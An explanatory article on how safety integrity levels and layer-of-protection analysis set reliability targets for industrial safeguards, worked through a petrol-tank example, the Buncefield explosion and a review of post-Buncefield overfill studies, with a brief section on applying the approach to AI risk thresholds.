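# Safety integrity levels and layer-of-protection analysis as models for pairing AI risk thresholds with control targets

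## How industry sets a required reliability for a safety function

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a band of required reliability for a safeguard, and layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) is one of the calculations engineers use to choose the level. Refineries, chemical works and other process plants use both to decide how reliable a shutdown system must be, given that it may sit idle for years and then have to work at once. The decision depends on how often the hazard would hurt someone without the safeguard and how often the operator or regulator will tolerate that harm. Some researchers who study the risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) want to set requirements for AI safeguards the same way, using a model's measured capabilities in place of the hazard.

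### From a hazard to a number

In a heated vessel at a chemical plant, pressure can build until the vessel bursts. The safety function that guards against this consists of a sensor that reads the pressure, a small computer that compares the reading with a limit, and a valve that cuts off the feed when the pressure exceeds the limit. Each time the pressure exceeds the limit counts as a demand. In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand define demands as the events to which a safety system must respond so that the equipment reaches a safe state. Between demands the valve stays open, so one that has seized open looks exactly like one that works. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the function does not work when a demand occurs.

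The required PFD follows from one division:

required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ frequency of harm without the function

Suppose a control fault raises the pressure in a vessel once every ten years, and each surge would burst the vessel and kill someone if nothing stopped it. Without the safety function, fatal accidents would occur at a rate of 0.1 a year. If the company tolerates a rate of 0.0002 a year, or one in 5,000 years, dividing 0.0002 by 0.1 gives a maximum failure probability of 0.002. The function may therefore fail on at most one demand in 500, which puts it in SIL 2.

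Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, state that the demand rate times the PFD must not exceed the tolerable frequency. This simple form holds only for a single safeguard where every unanswered demand ends in harm. If only half the surges would burst the vessel, the frequency of harm without the shutdown function falls to 0.05 a year and the required PFD rises to 0.004. If instead the vessel has an independent relief valve that fails one time in a hundred, the frequency of harm without the shutdown function is 0.001 a year and the required PFD is 0.2. The shutdown function then needs no SIL, because the SIL bands cover only PFDs below 0.1. LOPA is a systematic way to make these adjustments for each cause and each safeguard.

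An error in either input changes the required PFD by the same factor. If surges occur once a year instead of once every ten years, the required PFD is 0.0002 and the plant should have bought a SIL 3 function. Someone has to choose the tolerable frequency, because engineers cannot measure it.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards for electrical equipment, defines the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, its general standard on functional safety. The standard uses one scale for functions that are rarely needed and another for those needed often or continuously.

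| SIL | Rare demands: average PFD | Frequent demands or continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly figure as years between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 |

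Each band spans a factor of ten, so a function can fall in the right band and still be too unreliable. A function with a PFD of 0.009 also counts as SIL 2, but on the vessel above it would allow 0.0009 deaths a year, four and a half times the tolerable figure. A careful specification therefore gives the required PFD as well as the level.

According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, the lowest figures in the table are also the lowest anyone may claim for a function under IEC 61508: one failure in 100,000 demands or one in a billion hours. The same chapter says it is odd to call the hourly figures for SIL 4 frequencies, because systems of this kind generally come nowhere near that many hours of operation.

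LOPA is one of several ways to pick a safety integrity level. The draft guidance in IEC (2025) also lists a fully quantitative method, a decision chart called a risk graph, and a matrix that sorts hazardous events by severity.

### Why the unit changes when demands are frequent

If a valve seizes once in fifty years on average and technicians test it once a year, it stays stuck for about half a year before a test reveals the fault. The chance that it is stuck at any given moment is therefore one fiftieth times one half, or 0.01. If a demand occurs once every ten years, multiplying the demand rate by this chance correctly gives one accident every thousand years.

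If demands come a thousand times a year, the same multiplication gives ten accidents a year from a valve that breaks twice a century, which is absurd. The first demand after the valve seizes causes an accident, probably within hours, but it also reveals the fault, and somebody then repairs the valve, so accidents cannot happen more often than breakdowns. Analog Devices, a chip maker, states the general rule that the rate of hazardous events cannot exceed the rate at which the function suffers dangerous failures that nobody detects. For functions in frequent use, engineers can therefore replace the PFD with a limit on dangerous failures per hour, abbreviated PFH.

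The two scales agree at about one demand a year because a year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000. At that rate, a PFD of 0.1, the upper limit of SIL 1, means 0.1 accidents a year. This is about 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is also the upper limit of SIL 1 on the hourly scale. Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics* confirms that the other bands match in the same way.

IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, has three modes. A function is in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year and in high-demand mode if they come more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, such as a controller that keeps a turbine below its bursting speed.

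The one-year line is a convention. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, calls it technically wrong and argues that the frequency of testing should decide the mode. The complaint is reasonable because, as the stuck valve shows, it matters whether a test or a demand is likely to reveal the fault first. Under the 1998 edition of IEC 61508, a function also counted as high-demand if demands came more than twice as often as tests.

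The choice of unit can change the answer. Lundteigen and colleagues work through the example of a drum in a flare system, the part of a plant that burns off gas when equipment has to lose pressure quickly. The pressure in the drum reaches a limit two to five times a year, and a safety function must then open a valve. If that fails, a mechanical element should open by itself at a slightly higher pressure. The tolerable frequency is 0.0001 a year. The function needs a PFD of 0.005 at two demands a year and 0.002 at five, both in SIL 2. At twenty demands a year it would need a PFD of 0.0005, which is in SIL 3.

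Those figures imply that the mechanical element fails one time in a hundred. On the hourly scale, the function could then fail 0.01 times a year however often demands arrive, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is SIL 1. The same valve facing the same hazard can therefore be rated SIL 1, 2 or 3. IEC 61511 permits either measure in high-demand mode but has no guidance on choosing between them.

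More frequent demands also require more frequent testing. With typical component failure rates, meeting the PFD target on the flare drum takes between three and four tests a year at two demands a year, and 36 at twenty demands a year. If the tolerable frequency were ten times lower, twenty demands a year would require 359 tests, about one a day. Lundteigen and colleagues consider testing on that scale unrealistic, partly because it would wear out the equipment. They would rather give credit for real demands that the function has handled correctly, and they want the industry to write guidance on how to do so.

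### Where the standards came from

The chemical industry developed LOPA in the 1990s, and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers published a book-length guide to it in 2001. IEC 61508 is a standard for any industry that uses electrical, electronic or programmable equipment to keep people safe. Its seven parts came out in 1998 and 2000, and IEC (2010) issued the second edition on 30 April 2010. The process-industry version, IEC 61511, followed in 2003, and the United States adopted a near copy in September 2004. The main parts of IEC 61511 now date from 2016, with an amendment to Part 1 in 2017. The "2026" version in the catalogue of IEC (2026) is a bundle of the existing texts.

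A third edition of IEC 61508 is close but had not appeared by early October 2026. The committee circulated the draft of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), for a vote that closed in May 2025. The later vote on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group with members on the British committee, expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

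Two of the planned changes bear on AI. The new scope clarifies the place of AI, which it treats as a class of software technology, but the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis. The scope also states that the series sets no requirements on malevolent action beyond that analysis, and it refers readers to separate security standards. The numerical method was developed around equipment failures rather than deliberate attacks.

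### Failures that have a rate and failures that recur

A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance, such as a spring weakening or a circuit burning out. With maintenance records from enough similar valves, an engineer can estimate a failure rate and use it with the test interval to calculate a PFD. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design, software or maintenance, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Suppose someone sets the pressure limit on the heated vessel at 12 bar when the vessel bursts at 11. The function will fail on every demand, however new the parts are, and a second identical unit will fail at the same moment.

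The numbers in the SIL table are targets for random hardware failures, as Analog Devices notes. For everything else, IEC 61508 relies on rules about how the function is built, which get stricter as the SIL rises. Some of these rules set how many hardware faults the function must tolerate. Under IEC 61511, a SIL 2 function in low-demand mode may consist of single components, but in high-demand or continuous mode it must keep working with one faulty component. A SIL 3 function must do so in every mode, and a SIL 4 function must keep working with two faults. Other rules cover management, quality control, design methods, verification and testing, and a device that satisfies them earns a rating for systematic capability. The lowest-rated device limits the SIL of the whole function, so a function whose software was written by a SIL 1 process cannot reach SIL 3, however low its calculated PFD.

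The second kind of requirement, systematic capability, is rated by how carefully the team did the work, not by how often the finished software fails. A team can therefore follow every rule for SIL 3 and still mistakenly set the limit at 12 bar.

IEC 61508 classifies every failure as random or systematic, and since it counts only hardware failures as random, all software failures are systematic. Statistics can still be useful in studying software failure, though some engineers have concluded otherwise. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* explains that a program that fails on a particular input will always fail on it, but when inputs arrive at random, so do the failures, and an engineer can estimate how often they occur. The estimate holds only while the mix of inputs stays the same. Once a programmer corrects the fault, the chapter treats the corrected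 program as a new item whose reliability is not yet established.

The chapter also finds a gap in the official definition of PFD. IEC 61508 defines it as unavailability, the chance that the equipment is not in a state to perform its function. A stuck valve is unavailable, but a program that runs and gives wrong answers counts as available, so on a strict reading its PFD is zero however often it errs. The plain definition given earlier, the chance that the function does not work when a demand comes, covers both cases, but the number of failures grows differently with the number of demands. A valve that breaks once in fifty years causes at most one accident per breakdown, provided someone then repairs it. A program that mishandles one request in a hundred will mishandle about a hundred in ten thousand, and will continue at that rate until someone notices.

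### The question for AI

In the AI proposals, a key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for risk, such as a model's score on a dangerous-capability test. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well safeguards work. Each has a threshold, and the KCI threshold applies once the model reaches the paired KRI threshold.

A capability threshold cannot by itself fix a safeguard target in the way that a hazard's frequency fixes a PFD, because the required PFD is one frequency divided by another and a test score is not a frequency. To get from the score to a figure like the heated vessel's 0.1 a year, someone would have to estimate how many people would try to use such a model for harm, how often they would try, and how often they would succeed without a safeguard. Someone would also have to state how frequent a harm of that kind society will tolerate. Dividing the tolerable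 frequency by the estimated one would then give the safeguard's required PFD, and whether the safeguard meets it would still have to be tested separately.

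## A petrol tank worked through a layer-of-protection analysis

Plants rarely have a record of how often harm would occur without a new safety function, because several faults can cause the same accident and some safeguards are usually already in place. LOPA estimates that frequency one cause at a time.

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel terminal in England. About 300 tonnes spilled before the vapour ignited, and the explosion wrecked much of the site and damaged nearby buildings. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then drew up guidance with the fuel industry and trade unions. Appendix 2 of HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) explains how to do a LOPA for a tank overflow.

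This example uses invented numbers. A depot fills a petrol tank from a pipeline about once a week. An automatic gauge shows the level, and an operator in the control room stops the transfer when the petrol reaches the planned height. If the level goes higher, a separate sensor sets off an alarm and the operator should close a valve. The depot plans to add an automatic shutdown function and needs to know what PFD to ask for.

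### Who could be hurt

A LOPA covers one kind of harm at a time, along with every cause that could lead to it. For this tank, the harm is a death in an explosion. Pollution needs its own analysis because the safeguards differ. For instance, the wall around a tank can keep spilled petrol out of a river, but it doesn't stop a vapour cloud from exploding.

The team first works out how many people the accident could kill. According to HSE, most analysts before Buncefield would have expected a fire and perhaps one death on the site. The guidance now assumes an explosion and divides the surroundings into zones. The chance of death is 1 within 250 metres of the tank wall for anyone outside a building designed to withstand the blast. It is low between 250 and 400 metres, and zero beyond 400 metres for a typical population. Sloping ground, nearby boilers or a larger spill can justify different distances.

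A large cloud needs still air, which is most common at night, so the team starts with the people present on a normal night. It then repeats the calculation for office hours, when more drivers, contractors and office staff are present but someone is also more likely to notice the spill. At the illustrative depot, one worker patrols the tanks at night and nobody else is within 400 metres, so the severity is one death.

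### How rare the accident must be

HSE publishes a matrix that sets lower frequency limits for accidents that kill more people. The matrix's middle category applies only if the operator has already met the legal test of reducing the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

| Deaths in one accident | Broadly acceptable | Tolerable if ALARP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 10⁻⁵ a year | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ a year |
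| 2 to 10 | below 10⁻⁶ a year | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ a year |
| 11 to 50 | below 10⁻⁷ a year | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ a year |

The limits in the middle column fall roughly in proportion as the number of deaths rises. One death at 10⁻⁵ a year and ten deaths at 10⁻⁶ a year both average one death in 100,000 years. Fifty deaths at 10⁻⁷ a year average one in 200,000 years, so the matrix is somewhat stricter about the largest accidents.

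The regulator publishes the matrix, but the company that runs the site must choose and justify the target. In July 2007 an earlier edition of the guidance, HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, stated that no recognised criteria existed for a single accident scenario. The published limits covered the total risk to one person from everything on a site, and were one in 1,000 a year for an employee and one in 10,000 for a member of the public. The 2009 matrix partly filled that gap, though HSE still offers it as "the following (or similar)".

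For an accident that kills 11 to 50 people, the ALARP column spans a factor of a thousand, or three safety integrity levels. Two companies with identical tanks could therefore aim for very different levels and both stay within the matrix, as long as the one with the looser target can show that doing more would not be reasonably practicable.

The limits also apply to each scenario separately, so the risks add up across scenarios. If ten tanks each cause a death once in 100,000 years on average, together they cause one every 10,000 years, which is the top of the matrix. HSE notes that a site with ten or more such tanks may need a separate assessment of the total risk.

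For environmental harm, the guidance uses a table from pollution permits. Serious contamination of groundwater with extensive loss of aquatic life is unacceptable if it happens more often than once in 10,000 years, while a noticeable smell outside the fence is unacceptable only if it happens more than about ten times a year.

The illustrative depot chooses a tolerable frequency of 0.00001 a year, or 10⁻⁵, the limit below which a single death is broadly acceptable.

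### What starts an overflow

The team next lists the initiating events. HSE suggests looking for equipment failures, human errors and outside causes, such as a refinery that keeps pumping after the depot has asked it to stop. One way to find these events is to write "overflow" at the top of a page and ask "how?" until each branch ends in a fault the team can assign a frequency to. The team leaves existing safeguards off the page at this stage, which keeps the diagram smaller and can reveal causes that no safeguard covers.

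Equipment failure data give a rate per year. For human errors, the team multiplies the number of times someone does the task each year by the chance of getting it wrong. If the operator at the depot handles fifty transfers a year and fails to stop one in 500 in time, this error would cause 0.1 overflows a year without other safeguards. The gauge also sticks or reads too low 0.1 times a year.

A broken gauge can only cause an overflow while someone is filling the tank. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, analyses a tank that is filled fifty times a year and takes 24 hours to fill each time. It is filling for 1,200 of the year's 8,760 hours, so he multiplies the gauge's failure rate by 0.137. Analysts may do this only if a check before each transfer would reveal a gauge that had already failed. The reduction never applies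 to the operator's errors, because the number of transfers already reflects how often the tank is filling.

HSE warns against relying heavily on such factors. The tank spends more hours filling in a busier year, and nobody may think to update the safety analysis when the depot wins a new customer. The analysis for the illustrative depot assumes that the tank is always filling.

### What counts as a protection layer

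A safeguard earns credit as a protection layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

To be effective, a layer must detect the problem, decide how to respond and act in time, without help from another layer. A sensor that sets off an alarm only detects the problem. If nobody is in the control room, or nobody can reach the valve, petrol keeps flowing into the tank. The layer therefore consists of the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve, and its PFD covers all four.

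In one of HSE's examples, petrol rises in the tank at 2.43 metres an hour. Based on timed drills, the company allowed ten minutes between the alarm and the end of the flow, so the alarm has to sound at least 0.4 metres below the overflow level. The guidance calls for the worst-case response time, including that of new staff and of experienced operators who have never seen this particular alarm.

In the simplest form of LOPA, a layer is independent only if it shares nothing with the initiating event or with another layer. An alarm that takes its reading from the tank gauge, for example, will not sound if the gauge sticks. People can be shared too, so under HSE's simplest rule, analysts cannot assume that the person whose mistake starts the accident will respond correctly to the alarm. An operator who has lost track of a transfer may be distracted, absent or convinced that the tank has plenty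 of room.

Having a second person check the work helps less than one might expect. If the first operator opens the wrong valve and then tells a colleague which valve to check, the colleague will check that same valve and confirm that it is open. If the first operator forgets the task, perhaps nobody will ask for the check. Operators may also take less care when they know somebody will check their work. HSE therefore asks the team to explain in writing how the checker would notice something the first person missed.

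An auditable layer is one that the company can test and keep records on. Technicians can test a sensor or a valve, and the company can check people's readiness through drills and training records. An operator who looks at the tank while walking past on most nights may well prevent accidents, but the walk gets no credit in the analysis. No procedure requires it, so it could stop without anyone noticing the effect on the analysis. A written procedure is not a layer either, because it cannot detect a high level or close a valve.

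### Circumstances that harm also requires

An overflow kills someone only if the air is still, the vapour ignites, the result is an explosion rather than a fire, and a person is in range. The team can therefore multiply the overflow frequency by the probabilities of these circumstances, called conditional modifiers, to estimate the frequency of fatal overflows.

These numbers are often the weakest in the analysis. HSE reports that some companies had used 0.3 for the chance of ignition, a figure that came from blowouts on offshore oil rigs. For a large cloud that lingers, the chance of ignition approaches 1. In 2009 nobody fully understood why the Buncefield cloud had exploded instead of burning off. The guidance tentatively sets the chance of an explosion in still air at 1 but notes that the true figure might be much lower or even zero.

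At the example depot, the air is still enough on one night in ten, and the patrolling worker spends half the shift in range. The probabilities of ignition and explosion are both set at 1, so the modifiers multiply to 0.05.

Modifiers have to pass the same three tests as layers. If the patrolling worker's duties include investigating suspected spills, an overflow will bring the worker to the tank, and the 0.5 probability of being in range no longer holds. Emergency vehicles and electrical switchgear can also ignite the cloud, so responding to the spill may make ignition more likely.

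### The remaining gap

For each cause, the analyst multiplies everything together, and then adds up the causes:

frequency of harm = sum over all causes of (frequency of the cause × PFD of each layer × each conditional modifier)

A factor for idle time, where the analyst claims one, goes into the same product. For the illustrative tank, the calculation looks like this:

| | Gauge fails | Operator fails to stop the transfer |
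|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the cause, per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alarm and operator's response | 0.1 | 1 (no credit) |
| Conditional modifiers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deaths per year without the shutdown function | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

The total is 0.0055 deaths a year. Dividing the tolerable frequency of 0.00001 by 0.0055 gives a required PFD of about 0.0018, which is in SIL 2.

If the team had wrongly credited the alarm against the operator's error, both columns would have come to 0.0005, giving a total of 0.001 and a required PFD of 0.01, which is in SIL 1. A depot that installed a function with that PFD would have a death rate of 0.000055 a year, five and a half times its target, although its analysis would put the rate exactly at the target.

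The operator's error accounts for ten elevenths of the risk, so a better alarm hardly helps. If the alarm's PFD fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the required PFD of the shutdown function would rise only from 0.0018 to 0.0020. Having the alarm sound elsewhere, where a different person could close the valve, would help far more. If that arrangement passed the three tests with a PFD of 0.1, the less demanding requirement of 0.01 would be correct.

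Other changes on site can also raise the required SIL. If the depot tells the patrolling worker to investigate spills, the modifiers rise from 0.05 to 0.1 and the required PFD falls to 0.0009, in SIL 3. If the accident could kill between two and ten people and everything else stayed the same, the tolerable frequency would be ten times lower and the required PFD would be 0.00018, also in SIL 3. For 11 to 50 deaths, the required PFD would be 0.000018, in SIL 4.

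The rule about the same operator also matters in an example from HSE's 2007 edition, which analyses a tank whose explosion could kill between two and ten people. The target is 10⁻⁶ a year. The main cause is an operator miscalculating the free space in the tank, which happens 0.052 times a year after allowing for cross-checks. The example credits two alarms, with PFDs of 0.1 and 0.017, and applies conditional modifiers that multiply to 0.0048. Two smaller causes bring the total to 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, about half the target. Both alarms rely on operators, and according to a note, a major distraction could defeat both.

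Under the simplest rule in the 2009 edition, the first alarm would get no credit if the operator who had miscalculated the space also had to respond to the alarm. The result would then be about 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, more than four times the target. The 2007 example has several operators in the control room, so a company could argue that someone else would respond, but it would have to show that this person was not relying on the first operator's figures.

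The analysis must also add up the accident rates from all the causes. Chambers, who works for HSE, found that some analysts consider only one cause, or calculate each cause separately and use the worst result. In his example, five causes can make a tank overflow and the target is 10⁻⁷ accidents a year. Taken one at a time, four of the causes need a SIL 1 function and the fifth needs none. Together, the five causes would produce 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year without the function, so it must have a PFD of 0.00456, which is in SIL 2. A function chosen for the worst single cause would have a PFD of 0.0167, and the accident rate would be more than three and a half times the target. HSE found many other errors in the studies companies carried out after Buncefield.

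Whatever the LOPA result, HSE asks for an overflow protection function of at least SIL 1 on every large petrol tank that the guidance covers, and prefers one that is automatic and separate from the gauge. Once the team has the required PFD, it still has to calculate whether a particular set of sensors and valves achieves it.

### Limits on how much credit a safeguard can earn

However good the evidence looks, analysts may not credit an ordinary control system with fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, which is 0.088 a year, or about one in eleven years. The control system here includes the gauge, the computer and the people who run the transfer. The gauge in this example, at 0.1 failures a year, is just within the limit.

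The limit of 0.088 dangerous failures a year applies even to a control system that has run for thirty years without one. HSE explains that staff may make small changes to the hardware or software of such a system without the review that a safety system would get. A good record may therefore describe an earlier version of the system. To claim a lower rate, the company has to design and manage the whole system under IEC 61511. Chambers notes that the 2017 edition of the standard keeps the limit.

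A second limit applies when a failure of the control system starts the accident and a protection layer uses that same system. The strict approach gives such a layer no credit. HSE also permits a looser approach, in which a single layer may share some components but can be credited with reducing the frequency by no more than a factor of ten. The analyst must show that the layer does not depend on the part that failed. In practice, the layer needs its own sensors and valves, because those fail most often, but it may share a computer with the control function. Some companies refuse to credit more than one function on the same computer because it is so hard to show that a single fault would not disable both.

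The factor of ten also applies to alarms. A company may not claim a PFD below 0.1 for a complete alarm layer unless it builds and assesses the layer as a safety function under IEC 61511, which includes having a specialist estimate how often the operator will fail. Even then, HSE does not accept a SIL 2 claim for a function that relies on an operator's response.

Published failure rates for operators are often far below this limit. HSE's 2007 edition cites a nuclear industry handbook in which a single operator fails to respond to an alarm once in 10,000 times, a thousandth of the limit. It uses that figure to argue that PFDs of 0.01 to 0.1 are conservative. The 2009 guidance is more cautious about all such figures, since results from one control room may not hold in another where staff are busier or the alarms are harder to tell apart.

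These limits make LOPA harder to game, but they discard information. A company with an excellent control system and decades of careful records may have to buy a more reliable shutdown function than it needs. In return, a regulator who reads the analysis does not have to decide whether each impressive record is relevant.

### The same tank on a risk graph

With a risk graph, companies can choose a safety integrity level without calculating any frequencies. IEC describes the method alongside LOPA in IEC 61511-3, and HSE considers it equally acceptable. The team answers four questions:

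- Consequence: how bad would the accident be?
- Exposure: how much of the time is someone in range?
- Avoidance: could that person escape if the safeguards failed?
- Demand rate: how often would the hazard arise without the new function?

The chart below is an invented one for accidents that kill one person. Accidents that kill more people would have stricter charts.

| Exposure and avoidance | 0.001 to 0.01 demands a year | 0.01 to 0.1 demands a year | 0.1 to 1 demands a year |
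|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely in range, could escape | No SIL | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| Rarely in range, could not escape | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Often in range, could escape | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Often in range, could not escape | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

The chart uses the same tolerable frequency as the LOPA, 0.00001 a year. "Rarely" means no more than a tenth of the time, and a chance of escape also reduces the risk by a factor of ten. The chart treats each answer as the worst value in its category.

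At the depot, the patrolling worker is in range half the time, which counts as "often". The worker might not notice a vapour cloud in the dark, so the team assumes escape is impossible. With the alarm protecting only against gauge failures, the tank would overflow 0.11 times a year, and 0.011 times a year in still air. That puts the demand rate in the middle column, so the requirement is SIL 3, one level higher than the LOPA result.

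The difference comes from rounding. The chart rounds half the time up to all the time and 0.011 demands a year up to 0.1, which together overstate the risk by a factor of about 18. Here the rounding errs on the safe side but requires a more expensive function.

Small differences in judgement could also lead three reasonable teams to give the same tank three different levels. A team that decided the worker could probably smell the petrol and run would lower the requirement to SIL 2. The four questions don't cover the weather, so another team might count every overflow as a demand and arrive at SIL 4.

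A risk graph is quicker to use than LOPA because it requires answers to four questions rather than failure rates for every cause. This matters in a large plant, which may have hundreds of safety functions. *On the use of LOPA and risk graphs for SIL determination* (2014) examines whether a risk graph can be as rigorous as LOPA when there are many functions to assess. A company can also screen its functions with a risk graph first and keep LOPA for those assigned the higher levels.

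Whoever drew the chart still had to choose a tolerable frequency and a value for each category, though a team that only ticks boxes may never see these numbers. Omron's *What Factors Should I Take Into Account When Planning To Use A Risk Graph* warns that the example chart in IEC 61508 is not definitive and may not give adequate safety in a particular application. Each company has to calibrate its own chart by checking that the levels it produces leave a tolerable risk.

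The questions can also be more complicated than they look. *An improved risk graph approach for determination of safety integrity levels (SILs)* points out that the standard question about avoidance combines five factors, including how fast the hazard develops, how easily people can recognise it and whether they have an escape route. The question about exposure combines how often people enter the area with how long they stay. The categories tend to describe extremes, so a team has no category for intermediate cases.

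A risk graph can also hide the mistake about the alarm. If the team at the depot credits the alarm against the operator's error, it will estimate the demand rate in still air at 0.002 a year instead of 0.011. The tank then moves one column to the left, from SIL 3 to SIL 2. A reviewer can question the 0.1 in the operator's column of a LOPA sheet, but the completed risk graph shows only that someone ticked the first column.

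## Fifteen fuel-tank studies reviewed after the Buncefield explosion

After the Buncefield explosion, British companies that store petrol in bulk had to carry out LOPA studies of their own tanks. Regulators twice reviewed batches of these studies and published their findings, which provide an unusually frank record of how engineers use the method in everyday work.

### What failed at Buncefield

Tank 912, which overflowed, had two safeguards against overfilling. A gauge showed the petrol level on a control-room screen and set off three alarms as the level rose. If the petrol rose above all three alarm levels, an independent switch was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

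The fullest account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, through which HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulate sites with major accident hazards. A delivery of unleaded petrol into tank 912 began at 6.50 on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 3.05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the level on the screen stopped rising while the tank went on filling. All three alarms depended on the gauge, so none sounded, and the supervisors normally relied on them to know when a tank was nearly full. The switch did not respond either. Petrol began spilling from vents in the roof at about 5.37, and the vapour exploded just after 6.00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, perhaps because the industrial estate next door was quiet early on a Sunday.

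The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. The supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top of its range and letting it settle, and sometimes called out the maintenance contractor. Nobody found the cause, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

The switch had a lever for testing it and a padlock that held the lever in its working position. The manufacturer had not made clear that the switch needed the padlock to work, and the contractor's staff, apparently thinking it was only there to stop tampering, left it off. After a test, the lever could stay in, or drop into, a position where the switch could not detect a high level. This was a systematic failure in which a proof test, meant to reveal hidden faults, could create one. The same fault could exist wherever a company had fitted such a switch without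 its padlock, and HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned other sites to lock the lever after every test. The regulators later secured convictions against five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

Before the accident, overfill protection at British fuel depots ranged from fully automatic systems to simple manual ones. The official investigation board recommended automatic protection of "high integrity", separate from the tank gauge, and a common method for deciding what SIL the protection needed. A task group of regulators and companies proposed LOPA as the method. The studies were due by June 2007, according to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* (2008).

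### How far the inputs differed

HSE passed 15 of the studies to its research arm, the Health and Safety Laboratory. In *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined seven in detail, labelling them Company A to Company G, and printed the main figures from all 15. They worked only from the documents and assumed the site descriptions in them were accurate.

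| Input | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes added together, per year | 0.000235 | 11.8 | about 50,000 |
| Conditional modifiers multiplied together | 0.00039 | 0.0675 | about 170 |
| PFDs of the existing layers multiplied together | 0.001 | 0.19 | 190 |
| Tolerable frequency, per year | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 30 |

Some of the printed figures need correcting before they can be compared. The probability of death for one study is printed as 10, evidently a misprint for 1, since only 1 reproduces the accident frequency printed for that study a few pages later. The table above uses 1. Another row must also be wrong, because it shows accidents becoming fifteen times more frequent once the safeguards are taken into account.

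The studies all give the frequency of causes in events per year, but they cover different sites and count the causes differently. The lowest total is for Company A, which received 14 shiploads of ethanol a year, and the highest is for Company B, which filled a petrol tank 192 times a year. The number of deliveries accounts for a factor of about 14 in the difference between these totals.

Most of the rest comes from what each company counted as a cause and what it counted as a safeguard. One of Company A's causes is a tank with less free space than expected. The company multiplied 14 deliveries a year by 0.001 for a wrong level measurement and by another 0.001 for an operator who fails to catch it, which gives 0.000014 a year. Company B counted every miscalculation of the free space as a cause, at 0.048 per delivery, or 9.2 a year, and included the safeguards later in the calculation. Either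 method can be legitimate if the company doesn't count the same check again as a layer of protection.

The two companies also assumed different rates of human error. Calculating the free space in a tank is much the same job at both sites, but Company A assumed the operator gets it wrong once in 1,000 times and Company B about once in 21. Company A took its figure from a table in IEC 61511. Company B used HEART, a method that starts with a typical error rate for a kind of task and raises it for conditions that make mistakes more likely. Chambers and colleagues found Company B's figures reasonable when they went through the causes one by one, but by the end they suspected the figures were too pessimistic.

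Leaving out the impossible row, the estimates with existing safeguards run from one accident in about 50 million years at Company A to one in about 500 years at Company G. Some of that difference must be real, since ethanol is unlikely to produce an explosion like Buncefield's and Company G's liquid behaves like petrol, but the studies don't contain enough evidence to tell how much.

### Where the numbers went wrong

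The most common fault was copying values from tables in the standard without showing that they suited the site. In nine of the 15 studies, at least one layer has a PFD of exactly 0.19, which comes from assuming 0.1 each for the equipment and the operator, when either failure defeats the layer (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Companies A, D and F also used 0.1 as the yearly failure rate of the tank gauge. That figure comes from the limit on how much credit a company may claim for an ordinary control system, so these companies used the best figure the standard allows as an estimate of their own gauge's performance.

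The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times in about fifteen weeks. That is a rate of about fifty a year, 500 times the default of 0.1. Somebody noticed the earlier failures in time, so not all of them would count as dangerous, but an analyst who used the default would have had no reason to check the maintenance history.

Other companies counted one piece of equipment twice. Company G listed three causes that involve monitoring the tank: the operator loses track of the level, the level instrument fails, or the gauging system fails. It then took credit for an alarm from the same gauging system, answered by an operator, with a PFD of 0.3. Removing that credit for those three causes nearly triples the estimated accident rate.

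At Company E, the same control-room operator had to respond to both the gauge's alarm and the supposedly independent one. The company multiplied the two layers' probabilities of failure on demand, 0.1 and 0.085, to get 0.0085. Chambers and colleagues would allow only one of the two layers, which makes the estimated accident rate at least ten times higher. Company B's two alarms had different sensors but ran through the same computer.

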